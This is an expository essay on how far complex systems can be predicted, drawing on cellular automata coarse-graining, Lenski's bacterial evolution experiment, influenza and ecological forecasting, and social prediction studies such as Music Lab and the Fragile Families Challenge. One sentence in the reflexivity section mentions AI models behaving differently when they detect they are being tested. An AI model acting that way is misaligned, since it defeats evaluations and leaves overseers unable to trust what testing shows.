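Weakly emergent behaviour can still be easy to forecast in outline. Bedau describes a variant of Life in which cells need exactly three live neighbours both to be born and to survive. Every starting pattern he discusses quickly collapses into a few small shapes that stay still or blink. If cells need exactly two live neighbours instead, a disorderly mass of cells spreads from almost any starting pattern. Someone who has watched a few runs can predict which of these outcomes will occur, though not exactly which cells will be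 live. A forecaster can still use such predictions, although Bedau doesn't count them as derivations because they rest on experience.

### The search for summaries

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for large-scale rules that hold exactly. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, published in 2004, divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol. They then looked for a new rule that would update the symbols correctly. If A is the original rule, B the new one, P the summary and a any starting row, the condition is

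P(A run for N steps from a) = B run for 1 step from P(a)

Running the full rule and then summarising must always give the same result as summarising first and then running the simpler rule. This is a strict version of the test for lumpable groupings. Unlike effective information, it directly concerns what the summary can forecast.

There are 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 ways to sort the possible blocks of N cells into two kinds, leaving out the two that put every block in the same kind. That is 14 for blocks of two cells and 65,534 for blocks of four, and the pair checked them all. Blocks of five have more than four billion, so for larger blocks they used a second method, which merges two block contents into one symbol and then makes any further mergers the condition requires. It fails if all the block contents end up merged into one symbol. They found a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were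 Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them made by mirroring, by swapping live and dead cells, or by doing both.

One success was Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. The summary uses blocks of three cells and marks a block "full" if all three are live. Under Rule 146, three live cells in a row require five live cells in a row the step before, as trying the other possibilities in the table shows. Those five require seven, and the seven require nine. A block is therefore full after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were full at the start. The full blocks follow Rule 128, which has a shortcut. To predict whether a block will be full after 300 steps of Rule 146, one only has to check whether it and the 100 blocks on each side are full now.

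The summary is exact but leaves out nearly everything. If each cell starts with an even chance of being live, the probability that a given block is full falls from 1/8 to 1/512 after three steps and 1/32,768 after six. Soon almost all the summary's forecasts are that blocks will not be full. These forecasts are correct, but they leave out the irregular patterns that the cells continue to form.

### What the summaries show

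Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost information. Some details are irrelevant because their effects soon die out, so dropping them makes no difference in the long run. Relevant details have lasting effects. In Rule 146, for example, changing one cell in a block that isn't full can alter the later pattern over an ever wider area, yet the summary stays the same. Discarding relevant details lets a complicated rule turn into a simple one, and whether that is worth doing depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

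A summary of Rule 110 can retain very little of the original. The sequence 01010 can occur in a starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. A summary that marks only blocks containing exactly 01010 is therefore blank after the start and follows Rule 0, under which every cell dies. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this summary is trivial. Their other summaries of Rule 110 drop only irrelevant details, so they are as hard to predict as the original. Some later accounts don't mention that the Rule 0 summary is trivial. For example, *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes Rule 110 as becoming a much simpler, predictable system.

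Trivial summaries also account for most of the total of 240. Only 30 of the 256 rules can produce every possible row. Each of the other 226 has some sequence that can appear only at the start, so it must have a summary like the one for 01010 if the blocks are large enough. Fourteen of the 30 just copy cells or add them up as Rule 90 does, sometimes with live and dead swapped. The search failed only for the other 16. Many of the 226 also have more informative summaries, but these aren't counted separately in the total.

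Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search for two-symbol summaries to blocks of seven cells. They found 56 new pairs of rules in which one summarises the other, and many of these were trivial in the same way. The 16 rules still had no known summary, and nobody had proved that none exists.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives better examples. One is a summary of Rule 184, a toy model of traffic in which a car moves one place to the right whenever that place is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells is enough to predict the counts two steps later, and the counts distinguish empty road, flowing traffic and jams. This summary is useful, but Rule 184 was already simple. Israeli and Goldenfeld also summarised a universal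 automaton with 14 states per cell, after choosing how to fill in the unused parts of its rule. That summary includes only three kinds of structure that never change.

The 2006 paper argues that such summaries should become common at large scales because the rules for large blocks are so repetitive. A rule for blocks of seven cells has 2²¹ entries, about two million, all of which follow from the eight entries of the original rule. In tests on randomly generated automata, those with more repetitive rules had summaries more often, even when the researchers required the summary to divide the states into two equal groups. The researchers did not prove their argument, and a summary that exists may still omit whatever a forecaster cares about.

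### Which questions can still have quick answers

If a system is irreducible, no general method can quickly find every detail from every starting state, but particular questions may still be easy to answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld give the artificial example of an automaton in which each cell contains a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. The whole system is at least as hard to predict as Rule 110, but someone who asks only about the digits can use the shortcut for Rule 128.

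Forecasters can also run many simulations once and reuse the results. Bedau notes that most random starting grids in Life soon produce a glider, and that one can measure how often. If 8,000 of 10,000 random grids did so within 100 steps, a forecaster could give the next one an 80% chance without running it, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The forecaster still can't tell which grids will be the exceptions. Symons and Boschetti (2012), in *How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems*, make a similar point about earthquakes. Geophysicists can't predict when a large one will strike, but they can identify the regions at risk well enough to decide where to fund stronger buildings.

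But leaving out detail does not always make a question easier. Whether a program running on Rule 110 will ever finish is a yes-or-no question about the whole row, and no algorithm can answer it for every program.

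## How much of evolution can be predicted?

Evolution is Scriven's example of explanation without prediction. Unlike a cellular automaton, which follows one known rule from a known start, evolution follows rules that biologists don't fully know from a starting state they don't know exactly, and chance mutations keep changing its course. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that replaying the history of life would produce different species and body plans, because each outcome depends on everything that came before it.

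Gould called this contingency, a term biologists use in two senses. As *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) explains, the same starting state may lead to different outcomes, or the outcome may depend on the earlier state. A population might fail to evolve a trait because the right mutation never occurred, or because it lacked an earlier mutation that would have made the right one useful. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) traces the dependence on earlier states to epistasis, in which a mutation's effect, including whether it is beneficial, depends on which other mutations the organism carries.

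### Twelve populations from one ancestor

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began a small, real version of Gould's thought experiment about replaying the history of life. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. This adds about 6.6 generations a day, and by 2017 the total had passed 67,000, according to Lenski's lecture slides. The researchers also freeze samples at regular intervals so that they can later revive them and grow them in competition with their own descendants. Fitness in this experiment is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's during that competition, so bacteria with a fitness of 1.5 grow 1.5 times as fast as the ancestor.

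Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski asked whether it was approaching a ceiling. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the two curves that the earlier team had fitted to 50,000 generations of data:

hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

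Here w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. Fitness can never exceed about 1.70 under the hyperbola. It has no limit under the power law, but it rises so slowly that it would reach only 2.25 after a million generations. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to just the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later gains accurately and the hyperbola underestimated them.

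The power law also has a mechanistic explanation. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so beneficial mutations that arise in different cells compete until the descendants of one cell take over. Mutations also tend to help less in bacteria that are already fitter. Suppose that a successful mutation raises fitness by a fraction s, and that s shrinks in proportion to w^(−g). A mutation with a larger benefit takes over sooner, in a time roughly proportional to 1/s. Fitness therefore grows by a fraction s in each period of length 1/s, which makes its growth rate proportional to s²:

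(1/w) dw/dt ∝ w^(−2g)

The solution is a power law with the exponent 1/(2g). An exponent of 0.095 implies that g is about 5.3, so bacteria that are 10% fitter gain about 40% less from their next successful mutation. Wiser and colleagues' full model, built on these two processes, also correctly predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster.

Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions between samples from nine of the populations and the same competitor.

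| Generations | Gain forecast by hyperbola | Gain forecast by power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The power law's predictions were much closer, although somewhat too low over the whole period. Its advantage may not extend to other organisms. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (2018) compared several models on yeast that had evolved for about 500 generations. A power law was the most probable, but the data could not rule out any of the other models.

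The average is also easier to forecast than any single population's fitness. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness gains ranged from 2.5% in one population to 7.6% in another. In 1988, someone who knew everything about the ancestor and the flasks but could not follow individual cells would have had to make the same forecast for all twelve populations. Later forecasts could also use each population's own history. Forecasts from the nine populations' separate curves had a correlation of 0.82 with their measured fitness at generation 60,000.

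### The citrate eaters

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that one population evolved the ability to use it after 15 years, or more than 30,000 generations. The citrate eaters came to dominate their flask and then diversified. After 30 years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability. Lenski and colleagues had to leave the citrate population out of their fitness test because the standard competitions no longer work for it, so the power law's success applies only to populations that still live on glucose.

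Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski used the frozen samples in 2008 to replay this part of the experiment. If citrate use required only one extremely rare mutation, bacteria revived from any date should have been equally likely to evolve it again. If it also required earlier mutations, bacteria from later samples should have evolved it more often. They did, though still rarely. The change was therefore contingent in both senses, because the population's history had made it more likely without making it certain.

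Leon and colleagues conclude that the population also had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition subsided. That would make sense if a weak initial ability to use citrate could survive only once mutations for faster growth on glucose brought smaller gains.

Records of the twelve populations would not have helped much with a forecast. After 14 years without citrate use in any of them, an observer could have concluded with 95% confidence only that each population had a less than 22% chance of evolving it in the next 14 years (because 0.78¹² is about 0.05). Even this limit assumes that the chance stays constant, and the replays showed that it had risen.

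### Traits and genes

Evolution can be repeatable in an organism's traits and unrepeatable in its genes. *Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (2014) defines a measure of how repeatable a trait is across many populations:

P = exp(S_within − S_pooled)

S_within is the average entropy of the trait's values within a single population, and S_pooled is the entropy after combining all the populations, both using natural logarithms. P is 1 if every population has the same distribution of values, because pooling then adds no uncertainty. If twelve equally varied populations don't overlap at all, pooling adds ln 12 and P is 1/12. The paper finds that P is generally low for traits not under selection, but can be close to 1 when selection keeps a trait near the same optimum everywhere. It also cites several experiments in which populations evolved similar functions while their genomes diverged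 strongly. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) describes this pattern in viruses.

Many different sets of mutations can produce the same trait, and selection favours the trait whichever mutations produce it. A biologist may therefore be able to predict that bacteria will become resistant to a drug, but not which genes will change.

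The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues against Gould by citing cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution. In *Evolution* (2010), he notes that bacteria and archaea, two very different groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming and the ability to live in very hot or salty water. Such cases make similar solutions likely in a replay. But biologists notice convergence in hindsight. To forecast it, they would also need to know how often lineages in the same situation did not evolve the solution. In Lenski's experiment, for example, eleven of the twelve populations did not evolve citrate use.

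### Influenza forecasts

Influenza evolves fast enough for biologists to check their forecasts every year. Vaccines take months to produce, so health authorities must choose strains around February for the following northern winter. Forecasters draw a family tree of the virus from the sequences of haemagglutinin, a protein on its surface that human antibodies recognise. They then estimate how fast each branch, or clade, is growing. If clade i has a share xᵢ of infections now and a growth rate fᵢ, its share after time t will be

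xᵢ(t) = xᵢe^(fᵢt) / Σⱼ xⱼe^(fⱼt)

where the sum covers all the clades. Small errors in the growth rates have large effects. If a clade with 20% of infections grows faster than its only rival by 0.3 per month, it will have 73% after eight months. If the true difference is 0.2 it will have 55%, and if it is 0.4 it will have 86%.

In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig estimated the growth rates of clades from their mutations. Their model distinguished mutations where antibodies bind, which may help the virus escape immunity, from mutations elsewhere, which they assumed to be slightly harmful. According to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load* (2015), they predicted with 93% accuracy which clades would grow and with 76% accuracy which would decline.

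Richard Neher and others showed in the same year that forecasts could be about as accurate without any information about antibodies. Their method, described in *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, ranks strains by how densely the tree branches around them. It has no parameters to fit, while Łuksza and Lässig's model has four. The two methods made very similar forecasts from year to year. Neher's group suggested that this might be because Łuksza and Lässig's model included a count of mutations that leave the protein unchanged, which is strongly correlated with branch length. Both methods may therefore have relied partly on signs that a clade was already growing, so the accuracy of Łuksza and Lässig's model is weaker evidence for its account of immune escape than it first appears.

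In *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution*, Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues (2024), including Łuksza and Lässig, now combine sequences with case numbers, laboratory tests of how well antibodies recognise each strain, and other properties of the virus to forecast the shares of clades up to a year ahead. Longer forecasts are difficult because the strains that will dominate may carry mutations that have not yet occurred. A major change in haemagglutinin also succeeds only if it arises in a virus with otherwise good genes. Citrate use depended on genetic background in a similar way.

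The fate of individual mutations is harder to predict. *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021) found that the branching measure used by Neher's group gave almost no information about whether a given mutation would spread to the whole population. Neher's group had tested something easier, whether the chosen strain resembled the future population more closely than a random strain did. A forecaster can succeed at that without knowing which mutations will spread, because a strain that shares most of its sequence with the others will probably be fairly close to the future population. Such a forecast is still useful for choosing a vaccine.

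Rodríguez-Horta and Barton (2026), in *Sequence-structured fitness landscapes predict influenza evolution*, report more success with individual mutations. They estimated the effect of each mutation by combining data from related variants, then simulated the virus's future evolution. Their simulations predicted the fate of circulating mutations and the future composition of the population better than a model without selection or one that extrapolated the growth of each variant. The result is very new, and forecasts published before a season begins would be a stronger test.

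### Forecast horizons in ecosystems

Ecologists have to forecast many species at once, along with the environment they share. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, propose comparing such forecasts by their horizons, with a minimum accuracy that the user chooses in place of a baseline. They first tried this on a simulated population that follows the Ricker model:

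Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜe^(r(1 − Nₜ/K))

N is the number of animals, r is their growth rate, and K is the number that the environment can support. At the growth rates the researchers used, the model is chaotic, and the correlation between the forecasts and the true numbers fell almost to zero within 30 generations. A more accurate starting count extended the forecast horizon only when r was also known accurately. When the researchers added chance to individual births and deaths, the horizon became very short, however accurately they knew the starting count or r.

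A real community of plankton from the Baltic Sea behaved similarly. Researchers kept it in a laboratory for about eight years and sampled it 690 times. A neural network trained on the data made good short-term forecasts, but the populations were predictable only 15 to 30 days ahead. The laboratory conditions were nearly constant, so changing weather can't explain this limit.

The forecast horizon also depends on what is being forecast. In another of Petchey and colleagues' simulations, several species competed for resources and evolved, but the forecasting model ignored evolution. Forecasts of the total mass of all the species stayed useful for longer than forecasts of one species' numbers, perhaps because competitors made up for any species that declined. A horizon can also be measured in distance instead of time. If a correlation of at least 0.7 counts as useful, the mix of birds at one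 site in North America is a useful guide to the mix at another up to about 600 km away.

Forecasting the effects of an intervention is even harder. Adding fish to a lake might increase algae if the fish eat the animals that graze on the algae, but other links in the food web might reverse the effect. The ecologist Peter Yodzis considered the direction of an effect determined if it was the same in at least 95% of cases. Petchey and colleagues report that many effects failed this test because the strengths of the interactions were too uncertain. More recent work suggests that ecologists can measure these strengths well enough to determine the direction, though more complex communities require greater accuracy.

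### When the same species behave differently

Measurements from one ecosystem may also be a poor guide to another. Two islands off South Africa are four kilometres apart, but one had many lobsters and the other was covered in mussels and whelks. When scientists put about 1,000 lobsters on the second island, the whelks, which lobsters normally eat, killed all of them within 45 minutes.

Elliott-Graves, in *Ecological Complexity* (2023), uses such cases to argue that ecosystems are hard to predict because they are causally heterogeneous, meaning that the causes at work vary across space or time. An Airbus A330 has a huge number of interacting parts, but engineers can use one model for every A330 because the same causes keep them all in the air. In an ecosystem, the local peculiarities that a general model leaves out may determine the outcome. Even interactions between the same species can change,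 as when soil microbes that help a plant grow later begin to hinder it.

Elliott-Graves gives an example of a failed forecast about the emerald ash borer, an Asian beetle that has killed hundreds of millions of ash trees in North America. Scientists used the climate of its native range to predict where it could live, and expected harsh winters to stop it spreading north. In their temperature data, which covered about 50 years, extreme cold had occurred roughly every six years. Such winters then became rarer, and the beetle spread beyond the predicted limit.

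Her argument shows why ecologists should be careful about generalising, but some of her cases pose a more serious problem than others. Extreme cold presumably still kills the beetles, so the forecasters mainly needed a better estimate of future winters. One rule might also cover both islands, for example that the more numerous species wins. The soil microbes are a harder case because the effect itself changes direction. But the description may have left out something relevant, such as a slow change in the soil. If so, knowing a site's past would improve the forecast, as it did for the badly grouped Markov chain.

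### A limit in principle or a shortage of data?

*The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (Beckage, Gross and Kauffman, 2011) distinguishes intrinsic predictability, how well the best possible model would do, from realised predictability, how well existing models do. More data can improve only realised predictability. The paper argues that the intrinsic predictability of ecosystems is low, partly because nobody can list new niches in advance. The first trees, for instance, created niches for plants that live on branches and animals that live in canopies. Similarly, nobody a century ago could have estimated the value of an internet search company, because neither computers nor the web existed.

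This is a good reason to doubt very long forecasts, since a model cannot assign a probability to an outcome its builders have not thought of. It is a weaker reason to doubt forecasts for the next few decades, because most of the relevant species and resources already exist. The citrate case also shows that identifying a niche is not enough to predict how it will be filled. Lenski's team knew from the start that the flasks contained citrate and that *E. coli* could not use it, but they could not have predicted which population would begin to use it, or when.

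Beckage and colleagues further conclude that ecosystems are computationally irreducible, so we can learn their future only by waiting for it. That does not follow, because a computer can run an irreducible system faster than nature does if we know the system's rules. Ecologists usually don't know them, but that is a different problem, which research can reduce. Pennekamp (2017) contrasts the claim of irreducibility with mechanistic ecological models that have made accurate predictions. Beckage and colleagues also accept that some broad features of an ecosystem are predictable. For example, ecologists may be able to forecast roughly which tree species will make up a forest, but not which one will fill a particular gap.

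The evidence that prediction has a limit in principle is strongest where chance events at the smallest scale have large consequences. Lenski's populations began alike and lived in identical conditions, so nobody could have used better data on their starting state or environment to predict which one would evolve citrate use. That would have required forecasting individual mutations, which no biologist can do. Influenza forecasts will probably face the same limit once most of their other errors are gone. The forecasters who studied the ash borer and Yodzis's food webs, by contrast, lacked facts that someone could at least have estimated better.

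## How much of social life can be predicted?

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought social scientists could usually predict general patterns but not particular events. In his 1964 essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", he argued that an economy, like an evolving species, has too many interacting elements for anyone to find out the state of each. A theory of such a system has to stay "algebraic", meaning scientists have the equations but can't fill in most of the numbers. Hayek called this an explanation of the principle. It supports pattern predictions, or forecasts of general features that many different sets of particular facts would produce.

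A small model of a housing market shows what he had in mind. At a monthly rent p, tenants want a − bp flats and landlords offer c + dp. The market settles where the two are equal:

a − bp = c + dp, so p = (a − c)/(b + d)

Someone who knew all four numbers could calculate the rent. Someone who knows only that b and d are positive can predict that the rent will rise if more people want flats (a larger a), and that a legal limit below p will leave some people without a flat. They can't predict the rent, or who will go without. Economists have similar equations for all the prices in an economy at once. Hayek cited Vilfredo Pareto, who helped develop them and thought it absurd to suppose anyone could collect all the data.

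Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are falsifiable. He said, for example, that the theory of evolution would be in doubt if horses began giving birth to foals with wings. But pattern predictions rule out less than precise ones do, and Hayek thought students of complex systems should accept theories that are harder to test. Moldoveanu, who introduces a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena*, doubts that this is necessary, because researchers can often turn a pattern into a number, such as the density at which cars on a ring begin to jam, and test the number strictly.

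*Lesser degrees of explanation* (Scheall 2015) separates two obstacles that Hayek tended to treat as one. The data problem is that nobody can fill in values such as a, b, c and d. The theory problem is that the equations leave something out. If investors buy flats because they expect prices to rise, the model above will give the wrong rent even when all four numbers are correct. More data would solve only the data problem. Scheall grades predictions by how many possible events they rule out, and concludes that nobody can say in general whether a complete theory without data would rule out more than a partial theory with all its data.

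A third possibility is that nothing a forecaster could have known beforehand determines the outcome. History happens only once, so it is hard to tell whether an outcome was unpredictable in this way or forecasters just didn't know enough.

### Eight histories for the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by starting the same market several times from the same point. Across two experiments, 14,341 visitors to their website, Music Lab, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. In each experiment, a computer assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, and divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Every song started with no downloads, and people in the eight worlds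 also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in a world, and its unpredictability by the average difference in that share between two worlds. A song with 5% of downloads in one world and 1% in another would score four percentage points for that pair. Some difference is bound to occur by chance, and a typical song in the first experiment had only about 17 downloads in each world. So the researchers also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured how much the songs' shares differed between the halves.

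In both experiments, the eight worlds differed from one another by more than the random halves did. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than in the independent group. If a song's share in the independent group is a fair measure of its quality, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

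In the first experiment, visitors saw the songs in a random order on a grid. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and the outcomes became both more unequal and more unpredictable. Salganik and colleagues plausibly attribute this to stronger social influence, but people may simply click on whatever is at the top of a list, which would have helped the leading songs even if nobody cared about other people's taste. The visitors also differed between the experiments, with 36% female in the first and 74% in the second. The comparison between the worlds and the independent group is much stronger evidence because it rests on random assignment.

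The researchers conclude that this unpredictability is inherent, and that learning more about the songs or the participants could not remove it. This conclusion holds for the information a record company might have, such as the average taste of each audience. Someone who knew every visitor's taste and order of arrival could presumably have made better predictions, just as someone who could foresee every mutation could have predicted which of Lenski's populations would evolve to use citrate. Social influence is probably stronger in real markets than it was on the website, because real markets add reviews, advertising and conversation.

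### Messages that spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tested how well outside forecasters can predict with the best available information about audiences and products, which may be the only kind they can ever have. They studied Twitter, where they had far more data than most social scientists ever get. They tried to predict a cascade's size, meaning the number of times users would pass on a tweet containing a link. Their data covered 852 million tweets by about 51 million people, all from February 2015. They fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

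The predictions used only facts that someone could have known before the tweet appeared. Many earlier studies had instead used data from the first stage of a cascade to predict the rest, which is much easier. A film studio can similarly forecast a film's total takings after its opening weekend. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but not for working out how to make a successful film.

| What the model used | R² on held-out tweets |
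|---|---|
| The link's content, topic and past success | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | close to 0.2 |
| The above facts about the user, the user's topics and past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

A model that used only the average number of retweets a user had previously received did almost as well as the model that used everything. Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining error comes from chance, since adding more information no longer helped. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because their description of content was crude. It consisted mainly of the website, its subject area and the words in the page's title, so the low figure in the first row doesn't show that a tweet's content hardly matters.

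A model can also be right on average and still have a low R². The model in an earlier study by Bakshy and others explained only about 34% of the variance in cascade size, yet its predictions matched the average size of cascades almost perfectly. Tweets predicted to get ten retweets got about ten on average, but many got none and a few got hundreds.

A simple model of contagion shows how this can happen. Let each person who receives a message pass it on to R others on average, with the actual number varying by chance (following a Poisson distribution), and let R be below 1 so that the message eventually dies out. The number of people it reaches, including the first, then has

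mean = 1/(1 − R)

variance = R/(1 − R)³

If R is 0.5, a message reaches two people on average, with a variance of 4. If R is 0.9, it reaches ten on average, with a variance of 900 and so a standard deviation of 30. Suppose half of all messages are of each kind and a forecaster knows which is which. The best forecasts are 2 and 10, and the remaining variance averages (4 + 900)/2 = 452. The difference between the two means adds a variance of only 16, so R² is 16/(452 + 16), or 0.03. Even with the right theory and complete knowledge of the messages, the forecaster does barely better than someone who forecasts the overall average every time.

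Knowing who starts a cascade helps much more, because some users have millions of followers and others have ten. Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on an artificial network of seven million users with a realistic mix of followers. They found that a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the network and the messages could sometimes predict cascade sizes much better than any model has for real tweets. But the advantage shrank when messages varied in appeal or when the forecaster's estimates of their appeal were slightly wrong. Small errors may matter because, in the formula for the mean, a small change in R can make a large difference. If a forecaster believes that R is 0.9 and it is really 0.95, the message will reach 20 people on average instead of ten.

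### Individual lives

A person's life might be easier to predict than the spread of a tweet, because it doesn't spread through a network. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik also helped to lead, tested this using data from a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes how 160 teams built models to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

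The best forecasts were not very accurate, with an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about a tenth, because √0.8 is 0.89. The winning models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

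*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* reports that the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. Teams using different algorithms tended to be wrong about the same children. This suggests that a more sophisticated algorithm would not have helped much with these data, but it doesn't show whether better data would have helped.

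Ian Lundberg and others took up that question in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), for which they interviewed 40 of the families. They also divided the expected error into two parts. The first, learning error, combines the bias and variance in Shmueli's formula. It is a serious problem when a study has more variables than families, and it helps explain why a model with four well-chosen variables was so hard to outperform. The second is irreducible error, the noise term in her formula. Families with identical records can have different outcomes, and no algorithm can tell those families apart.

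Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of records. Lundberg and others divide its causes into facts that researchers measured badly, facts they didn't measure and events that had not yet happened when the data were collected. Researchers could reduce the first two by asking better questions and more of them. They can't record when a child is nine that a parent will die three years later, although they may be able to estimate the risk.

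Government registers offer many more cases than a survey. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and others used Danish records of people's diagnoses, jobs and incomes. They arranged each person's records in order, like the words of a text, and trained a network similar to a language model on them. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years better than standard mortality tables and several other methods. The result doesn't contradict the Fragile Families Challenge, because the two predicted different outcomes. Illness often precedes death by years and appears in medical registers, while a teenager's quarrel with a teacher usually isn't recorded. Using registers of that size to predict school grades would be a fair test of whether the earlier failure was due to a shortage of cases.

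### Estimating a ceiling from a record

All these studies measured how well particular models did, and future models might do better. Some researchers try to estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach. Xu and colleagues point out that researchers who knew this limit could judge whether an algorithm is worth more effort.

The best-known estimate is *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), by Chaoming Song and others. They used three months of records from about 50,000 mobile phone users, which showed roughly where each person was from hour to hour. For each user they estimated the entropy S of the next location given all the earlier ones. As with the Markov chains, this is the uncertainty in bits that remains after taking the past into account. They estimated it from how repetitive the record was:

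S ≈ n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ)

Here n is the length of the record, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest sequence of places starting at step i that had not occurred before. Someone with a strict routine repeats long sequences, so the Λs are large and the entropy is low. The typical user had an entropy of about 0.8 bits.

Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, turns this into a limit on accuracy. Imagine a forecaster who names the user's next location correctly with probability Π, out of N possible locations. To tell someone where the user actually went, one could first say whether the forecast was right. This takes on average at most

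H(Π) = Π log₂(1/Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(1/(1 − Π)) bits

If the forecast was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − Π, one must also say which of the other N − 1 places it was, and this takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The two amounts together must cover all the uncertainty there was:

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

For a user with 50 possible locations and an entropy of 0.8 bits, a forecasting accuracy of 95% would make the right-hand side 0.29 + 0.05 × 5.61 = 0.57 bits. This is less than the user's entropy, so 95% is impossible. An accuracy of 90% gives 1.03 bits, which is allowed. The two sides are equal at about 93%, which is also the typical ceiling that Song and others found. They were surprised by how little this ceiling varied between people who travelled a lot and people who stayed close to home.

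The ceiling assumes that people's habits stay the same throughout the record and afterwards, and that the record is long enough to reveal them. It also applies only to forecasts made from that record. Someone who read the user's diary might do better than 93%, because it could list a dentist's appointment that couldn't be predicted from past movements. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that any method can reach the ceiling.

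The 93% figure also depends on what is being predicted. People mostly stay where they are from one hour to the next, so "the same place as now" is usually a good forecast. Edin Lind Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard (2017) used location data from 604 people in Copenhagen to estimate how predictable each person's next location was, regardless of how long they stayed put first. The upper limit fell to about 71%. The 93% figure therefore applies to hourly positions on a coarse map, and is little evidence of whether anyone can foresee an unusual journey.

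### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People, unlike the weather, react to forecasts about themselves, so a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. This is called reflexivity. Some AI models similarly behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them. "Leading the Herd Astray" (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a later version of Music Lab that showed how strong reflexivity can be. Once the songs had built up some downloads, the researchers swapped the counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered, however, so the false counts could not reshape the whole market.

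People also react to policies, which can ruin a forecast based on past behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, and it is now called the Lucas critique. His target was the practice of fitting equations to past economic data and then using them to predict the effects of a new policy. Take an economy in which unemployment u depends on how far inflation π differs from what people expected, πᵉ, all in per cent:

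u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Suppose people expect inflation of 2% for many years. Unemployment is 5% in years when inflation is 2%, and 4% in years when inflation is 4%. An economist unaware of these expectations finds that the equation u = 6 − 0.5π, where u is unemployment and π is inflation, fits the data perfectly. The equation would also pass any test on held-out years from the same period. The government therefore aims for 4% inflation every year, hoping to keep unemployment at 4%. But people soon come to expect 4% inflation, so the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero. Unemployment returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 4%. In the scheme by Hofman and others, the economist used a predictive model for a task that needed an integrative one.

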